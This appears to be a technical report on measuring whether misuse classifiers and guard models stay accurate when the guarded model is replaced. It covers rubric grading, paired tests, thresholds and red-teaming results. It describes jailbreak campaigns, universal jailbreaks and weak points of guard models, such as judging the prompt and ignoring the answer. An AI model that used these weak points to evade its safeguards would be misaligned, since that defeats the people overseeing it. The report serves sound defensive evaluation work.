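Plain questions to a helpful-only model produce better answers than most attackers will get, because jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The developer should therefore ask each question both plainly and with jailbreaks, including some that were not in the classifier's training data. Sharma and colleagues kept 5,681 jailbreak attempts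 out of training for their tests.

Attackers often change a question's meaning when they reword it to get past safeguards. This probably explains why only about 16% of a sample of prompts from the bug-bounty programme succeeded when Sharma and colleagues gave them to a helpful-only model. At that rate, a developer would need about 6,250 prompts to collect 1,000 harmful completions.

Test prompts also have to be new to the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) whose exchanges had never been in the training data. Splitting the data by person is safer than splitting it by exchange, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other.

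### Grading answers with a rubric

Grading decides which answers count as harmful completions, and the number of these completions is the denominator of the detection rate. Sharma and colleagues graded answers with rubrics, which list the points a full answer to each question should contain.

Suppose the forbidden question is how to bake sourdough. A helpful-only model answers it five times, and a language model lists the key points of each answer by topic, such as the ratio of water to flour or the oven temperature. A typical answer has 8 to 18 topics. The language model then merges the five lists into one rubric of points the answers share. Most helpful-only answers cover about two thirds of the rubric. Let $\alpha$ be the average number of topics they cover.

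Another language model counts how many of the rubric's topics appear in the answer. In the bug-bounty programme, an attack succeeded on a question if its answer covered at least $\lceil\alpha/2\rceil$ topics, where $\alpha$ is the score of an average unguarded answer. The later automated tests used a lower threshold, $\max(2,\lceil\alpha/4\rceil)$, but also required a language model to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. The researchers added this check because rubric scores alone had marked some harmless answers as harmful. They also removed refusals and converted coded or translated answers into plain English before grading.

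Long answers can score too well on a rubric. Some of the most successful bug-bounty attackers got the model to write at great length, and the answers gained points for their volume and tangential detail. A successor that naturally writes more could gain points in the same way. In a hypothetical test, 1,000 of its answers are truly harmful and the classifier flags 970 of them, so the true detection rate is 97%. If the grader also marks 40 harmless answers as harmful, and the classifier correctly lets them through, measured detection falls to 970 out of 1,040, or 93.3%, a drop of almost four percentage points caused entirely by grading errors.

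It is more dangerous for the grader to mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one than the reverse, because the harmful answer is then dropped from the test and nobody learns whether the classifier caught it. This is most likely with content the old model couldn't produce. A grader built from the same base model as the classifier may miss the same answers, which would make detection look better than it is.

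Language models are not yet reliable enough to grade answers unchecked. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods of judging harmfulness, found that the best language-model judge that relied only on a prompt scored below two versions of ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. Experts should read every harmful answer the classifier missed and a random sample of the answers graded harmless.

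### When the rubric changes with the model

A rubric made from the successor's answers requires more of a successful attack than one made from the old model's. Suppose, for illustration, that the old model's full answer meets 12 criteria and the successor's meets 30. If an attack must meet half the criteria to succeed, the threshold rises from 6 to 15. An answer that gets past the classifier and meets 12 criteria then counts as a failed attack, although it contains everything the old model could have given.

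The higher bar can also make the classifier look better. In the invented results below, every answer also meets at least six of the old criteria.

| Criteria met out of 30 | Answers | Flagged | Missed | Harmful by the old rubric | Harmful by the new rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | 300 | 255 | 45 | Yes | No |
| 15 to 30 | 700 | 686 | 14 | Yes | Yes |

The classifier detects 941 of 1,000 harmful completions (94.1%) under the old rubric and 686 of 700 (98%) under the new one. The completions and the classifier's verdicts are the same in both cases, but there are 45 fewer misses under the new rubric because it labels fewer completions as harmful.

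Keeping only the old rubric would cause a different problem, because answers would earn no credit for anything beyond the old model's knowledge. An answer that meets five of the old criteria and 15 new ones would score just under half on the old rubric, yet it may be far more useful to an attacker than the old model's best answer.

Developers should therefore report detection against both a fixed rubric made from the old model's answers and a refreshed one made from the successor's. For the release decision, they should count an answer as harmful if it passes either rubric. To compare the models, they should use the fixed rubric, because the old model's full answers meet only 12 criteria and would all fail the refreshed one, leaving no harmful answers from the old model to compare.

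The same problem can affect published results. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it reaches half the score of a model without safeguards, so the threshold rises if a stronger model supplies the reference answers. They also replaced four of their eight target questions between campaigns, and the systems they compared guarded different models. The rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from one campaign to the next, but changes in the questions, the guarded model or the grading could explain some of that fall.

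### Running the classifier unchanged

The developer should run the classifier with the same weights, threshold, text limits and surrounding software as in deployment. Changing the threshold could later restore some detection, but changing it during this test would hide how much detection fell with the new model. An activation probe, however, has to be refitted to the successor, so the developer can only compare the old probe on the old model with the new probe on the new one.

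If the system has both an input and an output classifier, the developer should test them separately. Both models receive the same prompts, so the input classifier's scores stay the same, and a combined result can hide a large change in the output classifier's detection rate. Suppose the input classifier blocks 900 of 1,000 harmful requests. Each model gives harmful answers to the other 100, and the output classifier flags 90 of the old model's answers but only 45 of the successor's. Detection by the whole system falls only from 99% to 94.5%, even though the output classifier catches half as many answers as before. An attacker who gets past the input classifier then faces only the weakened output classifier. The developer should therefore run the output classifier on every answer, including answers to requests that the input classifier would have blocked.

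For a streaming classifier, the developer should record where the first flag occurs and grade the text that came before it. Cunningham and colleagues graded whole answers but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, which they acknowledge may understate how many attacks succeed.

If detection falls, the developer can compare results by text type, length and format to see where. To find out why, the developer can have another model rewrite the missed answers in the old model's format without changing their content. If the classifier then flags them, the wording or layout was probably the problem; if not, the content is more likely the cause. Rewriting can itself change scores, so some of the old model's answers should be rewritten the same way for comparison. If the two answers in every pair get nearly identical scores, the classifier may be judging the prompt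 and ignoring the answer, as some guards do.

The developer should test the false-positive rate separately by having the successor answer the same harmless requests used to set the threshold, plus difficult but permitted questions in the sensitive subjects. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and harmless chemistry questions from public chats and science exams.

When false positives are rare, even 5,000 conversations give only a rough estimate of their rate. At a rate of 0.1%, the developer would expect five flags, and five flags are compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 0.23%. With 50 flags in 50,000 conversations, the range narrows to about 0.07% to 0.13%.

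The choice of harmless text matters too. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard that was trained without ordinary harmless text and gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts scores near 1. Keeping false positives down required a threshold of 0.9995, at which the guard caught only 40% of harmful requests. If the successor's harmless answers score higher than the old model's, a developer with a strict limit on false positives could face a milder version of the same tradeoff.

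The developer should also state which version of the old system it is using for comparison. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Fable 5's safeguards may have behaved differently later.

### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Suppose both models give harmful completions to the same 1,000 prompts, one answer each. The counts below are invented.

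| | Successor's answer flagged | Successor's answer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's answer flagged | 925 | 45 | 970 |
| Old model's answer missed | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Detection falls from 97% to 94%. The 940 prompts on which the classifier gave both answers the same verdict cancel out, so the change comes entirely from the other 60. Let $b=45$ be the number of prompts where it caught only the old model's answer, $c=15$ the number where it caught only the successor's, and $n=1{,}000$ the total. The fall in detection and its standard error are

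$$
\hat\delta=\frac{b-c}{n}=0.03,\qquad
\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}\approx 0.0077 .
$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether the 60 differing verdicts could plausibly be chance. If the change of model made no difference, they should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

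$$
\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{30^2}{60}=15 .
$$

A value this large would arise by chance only about once in 10,000 tests, so the fall is almost certainly real for prompts like these.

Using the same prompts for both models makes the comparison more precise, because some prompts are harder for the classifier whichever model answers them. The developer would need about 1,450 prompts per model to get the same precision with separate sets. Pairing also saves experts time, because they need to read only the 60 pairs with differing verdicts to correct any grading errors that affect the result. They can do this without knowing which model wrote which answer.

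The interval matters more for the decision than whether the test finds a significant difference. Suppose the developer would accept a fall of at most two points. The classifier would pass only if the whole interval lay below two, and most of it lies above. If the same proportions came from only 200 prompts, the interval would run from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 6.4, and McNemar's statistic would be 3, below the usual cut-off of 3.84. The developer could then truthfully report no significant difference, even though detection might have fallen by six points.

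The paired comparison excludes prompts to which only the successor gives a harmful completion, and these may be the most important ones. Suppose there are 240 such prompts and the classifier flags 204 of the completions, or 85%. It then flags 1,144 of the successor's 1,240 harmful completions overall, or 92.3%. The developer should report this overall rate alongside the paired result, and the 85% separately.

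### How many answers are enough

A test with no misses can still leave a worrying miss rate possible. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$
p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

After 300 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

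These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and several answers to one prompt are not. They tend to share facts, structure and wording, so a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others. Suppose the 300 answers came from 30 prompts, ten answers each. If the classifier always gives the same result for all ten answers to a prompt, the developer has effectively run only 30 trials, and a miss rate of 9.5% remains possible.

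Usually the answers to one prompt are only partly alike. If $N$ is the total number of answers, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$
N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.
$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the 300 answers are worth about 55 independent ones, and the plausible miss rate rises to about 5%. Paraphrases of one question cause the same problem, even if the developer counts them as separate prompts. Extra answers help find rare failures, but new questions do more to narrow the estimate. When a test includes several answers per question, the developer can calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole questions instead of individual answers.

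To plan a paired test, the developer needs a guess at the share of prompts, $\psi$, on which the two verdicts will differ. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

$$
n\approx\frac{7.84\,\psi}{\delta^2}
$$

prompts. If verdicts differ on 6% of prompts, as in the example, detecting a three-point fall takes about 520, and detecting a one-point fall takes about 4,700.

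The test needs enough answers of each type of text to estimate a detection rate for that type. If only 50 of the answers are code and the classifier catches 40 of them, the true detection rate for code could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. The developer can collect extra examples of rare types, then weight each type by its expected share when calculating the overall rate. If the developer compares many types, detection will probably appear to drop for a few by chance, so it should confirm those drops with new prompts.

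AISI has released a tool called optstop that can help divide the effort by continuing tests where uncertainty is high and stopping them where estimates are precise or stable. The developer shouldn't stop testing merely because the detection rate looks good at that moment, since doing so would tend to overstate the rate.

Human attack campaigns are valuable for finding new jailbreaks, but they usually produce too few successes for precise comparisons. Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on their older system and two in 226,000 on the system with an exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but if the true rates were equal, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would still occur about a quarter of the time, even if the vulnerabilities were independent events.

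## What published tests show about classifiers facing another model's text

Developers may have run paired tests like this privately, but no known public study measures a frontier developer's classifier, unchanged, on the actual successor to the model it guarded. The published evidence comes from related experiments, in which researchers changed the model that wrote the answers, put the same answers in a different style, or changed the dataset or the attack.

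### Open guards scored by writer

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine open guard models, which are misuse classifiers that anyone can download, on answers to jailbreak attempts. They grouped the answers by the model that wrote them and kept the ten models with enough answers. The table shows the lowest and highest F1 scores for five of the guard models.

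| Guard | Whose answers it trained on | Lowest F1 (writer) | Highest F1 (writer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 94.5 (Zephyr) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | Several models | 80.0 (Llama 2) | 100.0 (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama models | 70.0 (OpenChat) | 88.9 (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama models | 60.0 (Llama 2) | 91.2 (Starling) |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | Mistral | 31.2 (Llama 2) | 89.3 (Zephyr) |

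Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on a single model's answers perform poorly on other models' answers. They attribute the better results of WildGuard and the HarmBench classifiers to more varied training text. The scores only partly fit this explanation. Llama Guard 2 was trained on one family's answers, yet its scores varied slightly less than HarmBench-Mistral's. Llama Guard 3 did worst on answers from Llama 2, which is related to the models that produced its training answers. The HarmBench classifiers also had an advantage because their developers had validated them on this same set of answers.

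F1 is also a poor guide here because it depends on what share of the answers are harmful. Suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If 50 of a model's 100 answers are harmful, the guard's F1 is 90. If only 10 are harmful, F1 drops to 64, although both rates are the same. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest score on Llama 2, which would be expected if Llama 2 refused most of the attacks and so gave few harmful answers.

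The Llama 2 test set may have contained very few harmful answers. A guard could get any of the nine F1 scores reported for Llama 2 on a set with just six, depending on its misses and false alarms. Larger sets could produce the same scores, but if there were only six harmful answers, a single verdict on one of them would change the detection rate by about 17 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also measured expected calibration error, which compares a guard's confidence with how often it is right. If a guard is 90% confident in a group of verdicts and 70% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 20 points, and the measure averages these gaps over all groups. WildGuard's error was 9.2 points on Qwen's answers and 37.3 on Koala's. The same WildGuard score therefore meant different things for different models, so an old threshold may not suit a new model's text. But the ten models tested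 were all roughly contemporary, so none can stand in for a much stronger successor.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 54,179 answers to a shared set of harmful requests, written by eight open models, most of them newer. Each guard judged every answer twice, first with the plain request and then with harmless Wikipedia passages added to the request. The answer was identical both times, but on average 8.4% of verdicts flipped. Of 150 flips labelled by hand, 64% went from right to wrong.

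They also report that answers from different models affected the guards differently. The experiment counted changed verdicts, so it doesn't give a detection rate for each model's answers. But it suggests that if people give a successor more documents to work with, an exchange classifier's verdicts could change even on answers the old model might have written.

Different models give harmful answers to different prompts, which further complicates comparisons by writer. In the corpus behind *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, seven open models answered the same 6,000 or so prompts. At least one model gave a harmful answer to 509 of them. Exactly one model did so on 159 of those, and all seven did on only 18. Models from the same family overlapped more. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave harmful answers and no other model did.

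If a guard detects one model's answers more often than another's, the difference may come from the subjects on which each model complied, unless researchers compare answers to the same prompts. The corpus records which model wrote each answer, so a researcher could train a guard on six of the models and test it on the seventh.

### The same answers in another style

To isolate style, researchers can reword an answer and keep its content. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People who had not seen the original labels then judged the new versions and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. Four open classifiers judged all the versions. Their detection rates were:

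| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (Llama 2) | 88% | 86% | 76% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 52% | 48% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 98% | 98% | 88% |

With only 50 harmful answers, each verdict changes the miss rate by two percentage points. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more answers when they were written as stories than in their original form, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. WildGuard missed five more, which could be due to chance.

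On stories, the three classifiers whose detection rates fell also had lower false-positive rates. HarmBench's false-positive rate, for example, fell from 22% to 14%. These classifiers had become more likely to call a story safe, whether or not it was harmful. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate instead rose from 12% to 18%.

This is good evidence that style alone can greatly lower detection. It probably overstates how much a change of model would lower detection through style, because a successor is unlikely to start answering technical questions as stories. Bullet points are much closer to how chat models write, and they made almost no difference. But the rewritten answers contained nothing new, whereas a successor's answers may include content that the older model's answers lacked.

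Rewording can also make classifiers that read internal states less accurate. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rewrote harmful and harmless requests with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak-style wrappers, then tested activation-based monitors on 15 open models. One monitor, Latent Guard, uses a model's internal states at the end of the user's request. In all 15 models, it ranked requests by harmfulness less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequency.

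Monitors that took their reading just before the reply began did better. With their thresholds set to raise as many false alarms as the models did, they caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But the improvement tracked each model's decision to refuse. If a developer refits such a probe to a successor, its scores may shift with which requests the successor answers, even when the requests are identical. The study varied only the requests, so it did not test monitors on a new model's answers.

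Detectors of AI-written text are a loose analogy for misuse classifiers, since every new model changes the text they have to recognise. These detectors depend on style, and a newer model may have none of the old model's habits. A misuse classifier is supposed to depend on content, and its task is easier in that respect because a harmful completion has to contain usable help however the model phrases it. But its task is harder when an answer contains an unfamiliar method, because it has to judge whether the method works, which a detector of AI-written text never has to do.

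### Trained on some datasets, tested on another

A few researchers hold out a whole dataset instead of a writer. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a simple activation probe to detect text that breaks a rule or is unsafe. They averaged a model's internal states separately over acceptable and violating examples, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new text's score is how far its internal state lies along that direction. The probe needs about ten labelled pairs from each dataset.

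Sadhu and colleagues combined examples from eleven datasets, leaving out one at a time and testing on it. They measured AUROC, the chance that a classifier correctly ranks a randomly chosen violating text against a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.849 with examples from the test dataset and 0.728 with examples only from the other datasets. A classifier based on word counts also averaged 0.728 on held-out datasets. When they left out every safety dataset, or every dataset on legal and regulatory compliance, the probe did about as well as guessing.

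Thresholds transferred much less well than rankings. When the probe's high-detection threshold was set on other data, its false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard, also separated compliant from violating cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but its F1 at its built-in threshold was only 0.158. Choosing a threshold with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804.

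After a change of model, a developer could see a milder version of this, in which harmful answers still score above harmless ones but the old threshold is in the wrong place. The evidence for that is indirect, because these datasets differ in subject and in what counts as a violation, as well as in who wrote the text. Qwen3Guard was also trained to recognise unsafe content, but here it was judging compliance with regulations. And a probe built from ten pairs per dataset is much cruder than a classifier fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples.

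### New attacks on the same guarded model

In the best-known test of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues ran jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of training against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model blocked 14% of them on its own and about 95% with the classifiers, so the classifiers stopped roughly 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

This gives some reason to expect a classifier to keep working after a change of model. Jailbreaks often make a model answer in an unusual form, so a classifier that stops unfamiliar attacks has already handled some unfamiliar text. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the answers, and Sharma and colleagues had set the thresholds with that model in place. The answers could therefore take new forms without containing any information that the model had not learned.

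The share of attacks that the whole system blocks is also a poor measure of the classifier, because it includes the model's own refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successor refuses half of the attacks itself and the classifiers stop 92% of the rest. The system then blocks 96%, slightly more than before, even though the classifiers have become worse.

### Two changes at once in Constitutional Classifiers++

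Cunningham and colleagues believe that changing the guarded model hardly matters, and they base this on the results of Sharma and colleagues. The jump from 14% to about 95% in those results shows that classifiers matter a great deal. But both conditions used the same guarded model, so the results can't show whether changing it matters.

The red-teaming results in Constitutional Classifiers++ are the closest thing to public data on this belief. A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Three of the tested systems had these results:

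| System | Guarded model | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 |

The one-in-four probability mentioned earlier, that chance alone explains the difference between the first two systems, comes from a short calculation. If both had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would fall in the second campaign with probability $\theta=226/(695+226)\approx0.245$, its share of the attempts. The chance of two or fewer falling there is

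$$
\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{15-k}\approx 0.25 .
$$

A 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about one twentieth to slightly more than two, so the exchange classifier may have been far more robust than the older pair or up to about twice as easy to break. Adding the third system, which also guarded Opus 4, gives seven vulnerabilities in 795,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. The corresponding probability falls to about 0.08, but Cunningham and colleagues had by then changed the target questions, the payments to attackers and the models from which they built the classifiers.

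More attempts would narrow these intervals but would not separate the effects of the two changes. If the exchange classifier by itself cut the rate of vulnerabilities to a quarter and Opus 4's answers doubled it, the observed rate would be half the old one. The result would be the same if the exchange classifier halved the rate and the change of guarded model had no effect. A stronger model might also resist jailbreaks better because of its own training, which would hide any loss of detection.

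To test the belief properly, Cunningham and colleagues would have had to run the older classifiers on Opus 4 as well, with the same questions and a similar effort from attackers. The second and third systems guard the same model with different classifiers, and their rates are almost identical, but comparing them doesn't test what happens when the model changes.

The counts also leave out some successful attacks. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The only attack on the single exchange classifier that got answers to every target question took 100 hours to find, whereas attackers on the older system reported an average of 27 hours for four such attacks. One attack is too few to show whether the classifier or the guarded model caused the difference.

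### Guards that judge the request

A guard that relies mostly on the request can look stable when another model answers the same prompts. It will also look accurate on any dataset in which harmful requests nearly always get harmful answers. Studies that compare answers from different models can't detect this reliance unless they include harmless answers to harmful requests.

Several open guard models rely heavily on the prompt when judging an answer. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama Guard 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, and replaced every answer with a single space. A blank answer is harmless, so the prompt should not have mattered. But the average probability the guards assigned to the blank answer being safe was 62% to 63% after safe prompts and 16% to 29% after unsafe ones.

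In a second check, on the corpus of seven open models, Llama Guard 3 was nearly useless when given the prompts without the answers, but four other fine-tuned guards kept between 55% and 72% of their scores on the same measure. These four might look fairly stable when a different model writes the answers only because so much of their performance comes from the prompt.

Lenin and colleagues studied the problem most closely when they built HaloGuard 2.0. The English version has 0.8 billion parameters and estimates the probability of harm at each token of an answer. It flags the answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row each score at least 0.70. Its first training set had 478,532 answers organised under a constitution of 46 policies. Several models, including some with reduced safety training, wrote the answers so that the classifier would not rely on one model's style.

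For each harmful answer, Lenin and colleagues marked where the harm begins and labelled every earlier token safe. But because nearly all these answers were harmful from the first token, the guard could do well in training by judging the request.

In the matched-pairs test described earlier, the guard gave both answers the same verdict in 286 of the 332 pairs, which suggests that it was judging the prompt rather than the answers. Lenin and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the fact that the guard never flagged only the harmless answer, but that is much weaker evidence, because a perfect guard would never do so either.

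The timing of false alarms supports the same conclusion. In a later version, 37.4% of them came within the first three tokens, before the answer could contain much. At the first token, harmless answers that the guard went on to flag had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.24 for those it let through.

### Correcting the shortcut

Adding harmless answers on dangerous subjects to a classifier's training data can reduce false positives, but it can also make the classifier miss more harmful answers. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones, the false-positive rate halved, but detection fell by 17 percentage points because the classifier had begun to treat whole subjects as safe.

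Lenin and colleagues therefore built a second set of 106,043 answers based on the guard's mistakes. They paired every harmless answer with a harmful one of similar length and vocabulary, written by the same generator for the same prompt. About half of the harmful answers began harmlessly, for example with a caveat or a refusal. A separate model checked both labels in each pair. They then trained a copy of the guard on this set and averaged its weights equally with those of the original, accepting the tradeoff described earlier between mid-answer detection and F1.

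They built a multilingual version the same way, starting from a different dataset. The English results below cover 12,347 answers in six benchmarks, and the multilingual results cover 29,053 answers in 17 languages.

| Measure | English: first version | English: released | Multilingual: first version | Multilingual: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 69.8% | 80.5% | 68.3% | 92.5% |
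| False-positive rate | 23.0% | 14.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 | 64.9 | 83.1 |

The improvement was uneven. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with many adversarial prompts, the English guard's false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but its detection rate also fell, from 71.3% to 69.9%. HaloGuard 1.0, a separate input classifier from the same developer, had an F1 score of 95.9 on the benchmark's prompts, while HaloGuard 2.0 scored 71.9 on its answers. The two scores aren't directly comparable because prompts and answers are labelled differently, but they are consistent with dangerous requests being easier to recognise than dangerous answers. In the multilingual version, detection was 95.4% for English but only 77.8% for Hindi.

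These gains probably overstate how well the guards would do on new data. Lenin and colleagues used errors from the six English benchmarks to design the second training set, and errors from the multilingual benchmark for the other version. They also used the test benchmarks to choose the English thresholds. In a check with held-out halves, the English F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, but this corrected only for the choice of thresholds. The benchmarks also contain wrong labels, which were involved in 19.4% of the 3,107 errors reviewed from an intermediate version.

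None of the HaloGuard scores is broken down by which model wrote the text, so whether the corrected guard works better or worse on an unfamiliar model can only be inferred. A guard that uses the answer more could lose more accuracy when another model writes it. Its measured detection could fall after a change of model while a prompt-reading guard's stayed level, yet it could still be the better safeguard, especially against attackers who disguise their requests.

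Testing on matched pairs from both models can distinguish these cases. In a hypothetical test, guard A detects 95% of harmful answers from each model but gets only 10% of each model's matched pairs right. Its steady detection rate mainly reflects the unchanged prompts. Guard B detects 95% of the old model's harmful answers and 91% of the successor's. It gets 85% of the old model's pairs right and 80% of the successor's, so its ability to judge answers has declined modestly.

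Anthropic's exchange classifier may share some of guard A's weakness, since Cunningham and colleagues reused an ordinary input classifier for the role without special training. But it does seem to make some use of the model's reply. The researchers found that attacks which scatter a harmful request through harmless text often became detectable once the model began to reply, because the reply tends to reassemble the request. Detecting these attacks therefore depends on what the guarded model writes, so a successor that handles the hidden request differently could change the result.

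## Restoring detection with a new threshold or a larger classifier

If the classifier catches fewer of the successor's harmful completions, the developer can try several fixes without changing the constitution. Lowering the threshold takes the least work because it needs no training. A larger or newer classifier needs a training run and may need more compute for every exchange. Changing the classifier's input can mean rebuilding part of the system.

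### Lowering the threshold

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless text has a mean score of 0, and the old model's harmful text has a mean of 4. The successor's harmful text looks slightly less like the training examples, so its mean is 3.5.

| | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3.09 | 82% | 0.10% |
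| Successor, same threshold | 3.09 | 66% | 0.10% |
| Successor, lower threshold | 2.59 | 82% | 0.48% |

Restoring the old detection rate makes false positives nearly five times as common. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, $\mu$ for the mean of the harmful scores and $t$ for the threshold, the two rates are

$$
\text{detection}=\Phi(\mu-t),\qquad \text{false positives}=1-\Phi(t).
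$$

If the harmful mean $\mu$ falls by half a point, the threshold $t$ has to fall by half a point too to restore detection. Harmless scores quickly become rarer this far above their mean, so lowering the threshold even slightly flags many more of them. If $\mu$ had fallen by a full point, restoring 82% detection would have raised the false positive rate to 1.8%, about 18 times the original rate.

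Suppose the system handles a million harmless exchanges and 100 harmful completions a day. The lower threshold catches about 16 more harmful completions and flags about 3,800 more harmless exchanges, or roughly 240 for each extra catch. A developer might accept that for biological weapons but not for petty fraud. False flags do less harm if the system sends flagged requests to a fallback instead of refusing them.

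If the successor's harmless text also scores half a point lower, lowering the threshold to 2.59 restores the original detection and false-positive rates. If harmless scores instead rise by 0.3, the same threshold flags 1.1% of harmless exchanges. The developer therefore needs the successor's harmless scores as well as its harmful ones before choosing a threshold. AUROC, the ranking measure described earlier, is a poor guide here. In the table's example, it falls only from 0.998 to 0.993 while detection falls by 16 percentage points.

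Lowering the threshold also works badly when the misses come from one type of text. If harmful instructions inside code had a mean score of only 1, catching 82% of them would require a threshold of 0.09, which would flag 46% of all harmless text. A smaller reduction might restore average detection to its old level by catching more of the other harmful text, while still missing most of the harmful instructions inside code.

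### What Anthropic's thresholds cost

Sharma and colleagues searched for the best pair of input and output thresholds under three limits on false positives: the half-point limit on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a rate of up to 5% on single WildChat questions, and a rise of up to five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark for refusals of harmless requests. A developer can repeat this search with the successor's answers. The input classifier's scores on the same requests will be unchanged, but its best threshold may differ. Raising that threshold slightly could leave more of the false-positive allowance for the output classifier, which needs it more. Results on the attacks used to choose the pair will slightly overstate its performance, so the developer should test it on other attacks.

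The prototype that outside attackers tested put robustness far ahead of convenience and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later chemical-weapons system added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But the two systems enforced different rules, since the prototype also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

When Sharma and colleagues also applied the later method to the prototype's constitution, the false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%. This is the fairer comparison with 44%, and still a very large improvement. The new classifiers also let through fewer of the attacks sampled from the bug-bounty programme, although people had written those attacks against the prototype. New thresholds were only one of several changes, and they did not measure how much each change contributed.

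Average refusal rates understate how often classifiers block people asking about chemistry. Of 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, the chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% that the guarded model would have answered, about nine times the rate on general traffic. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. A lower threshold would add to these false positives, and chemists would notice long before most users.

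Anthropic has deliberately accepted more false positives for stronger models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a guide to the model's fallback, Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards first for robustness. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic again chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the new model was more capable there.

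Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities with the model. Allowing this use can reduce false positives even if the classifier gets no better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

A wide margin can also be a stopgap. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but had to rewrite the constitution and retrain the classifier to do so.

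### Training a larger classifier

A new threshold doesn't change how much the scores of harmful and harmless text overlap, but a better classifier can reduce that overlap and catch more misuse at the same false-positive rate.

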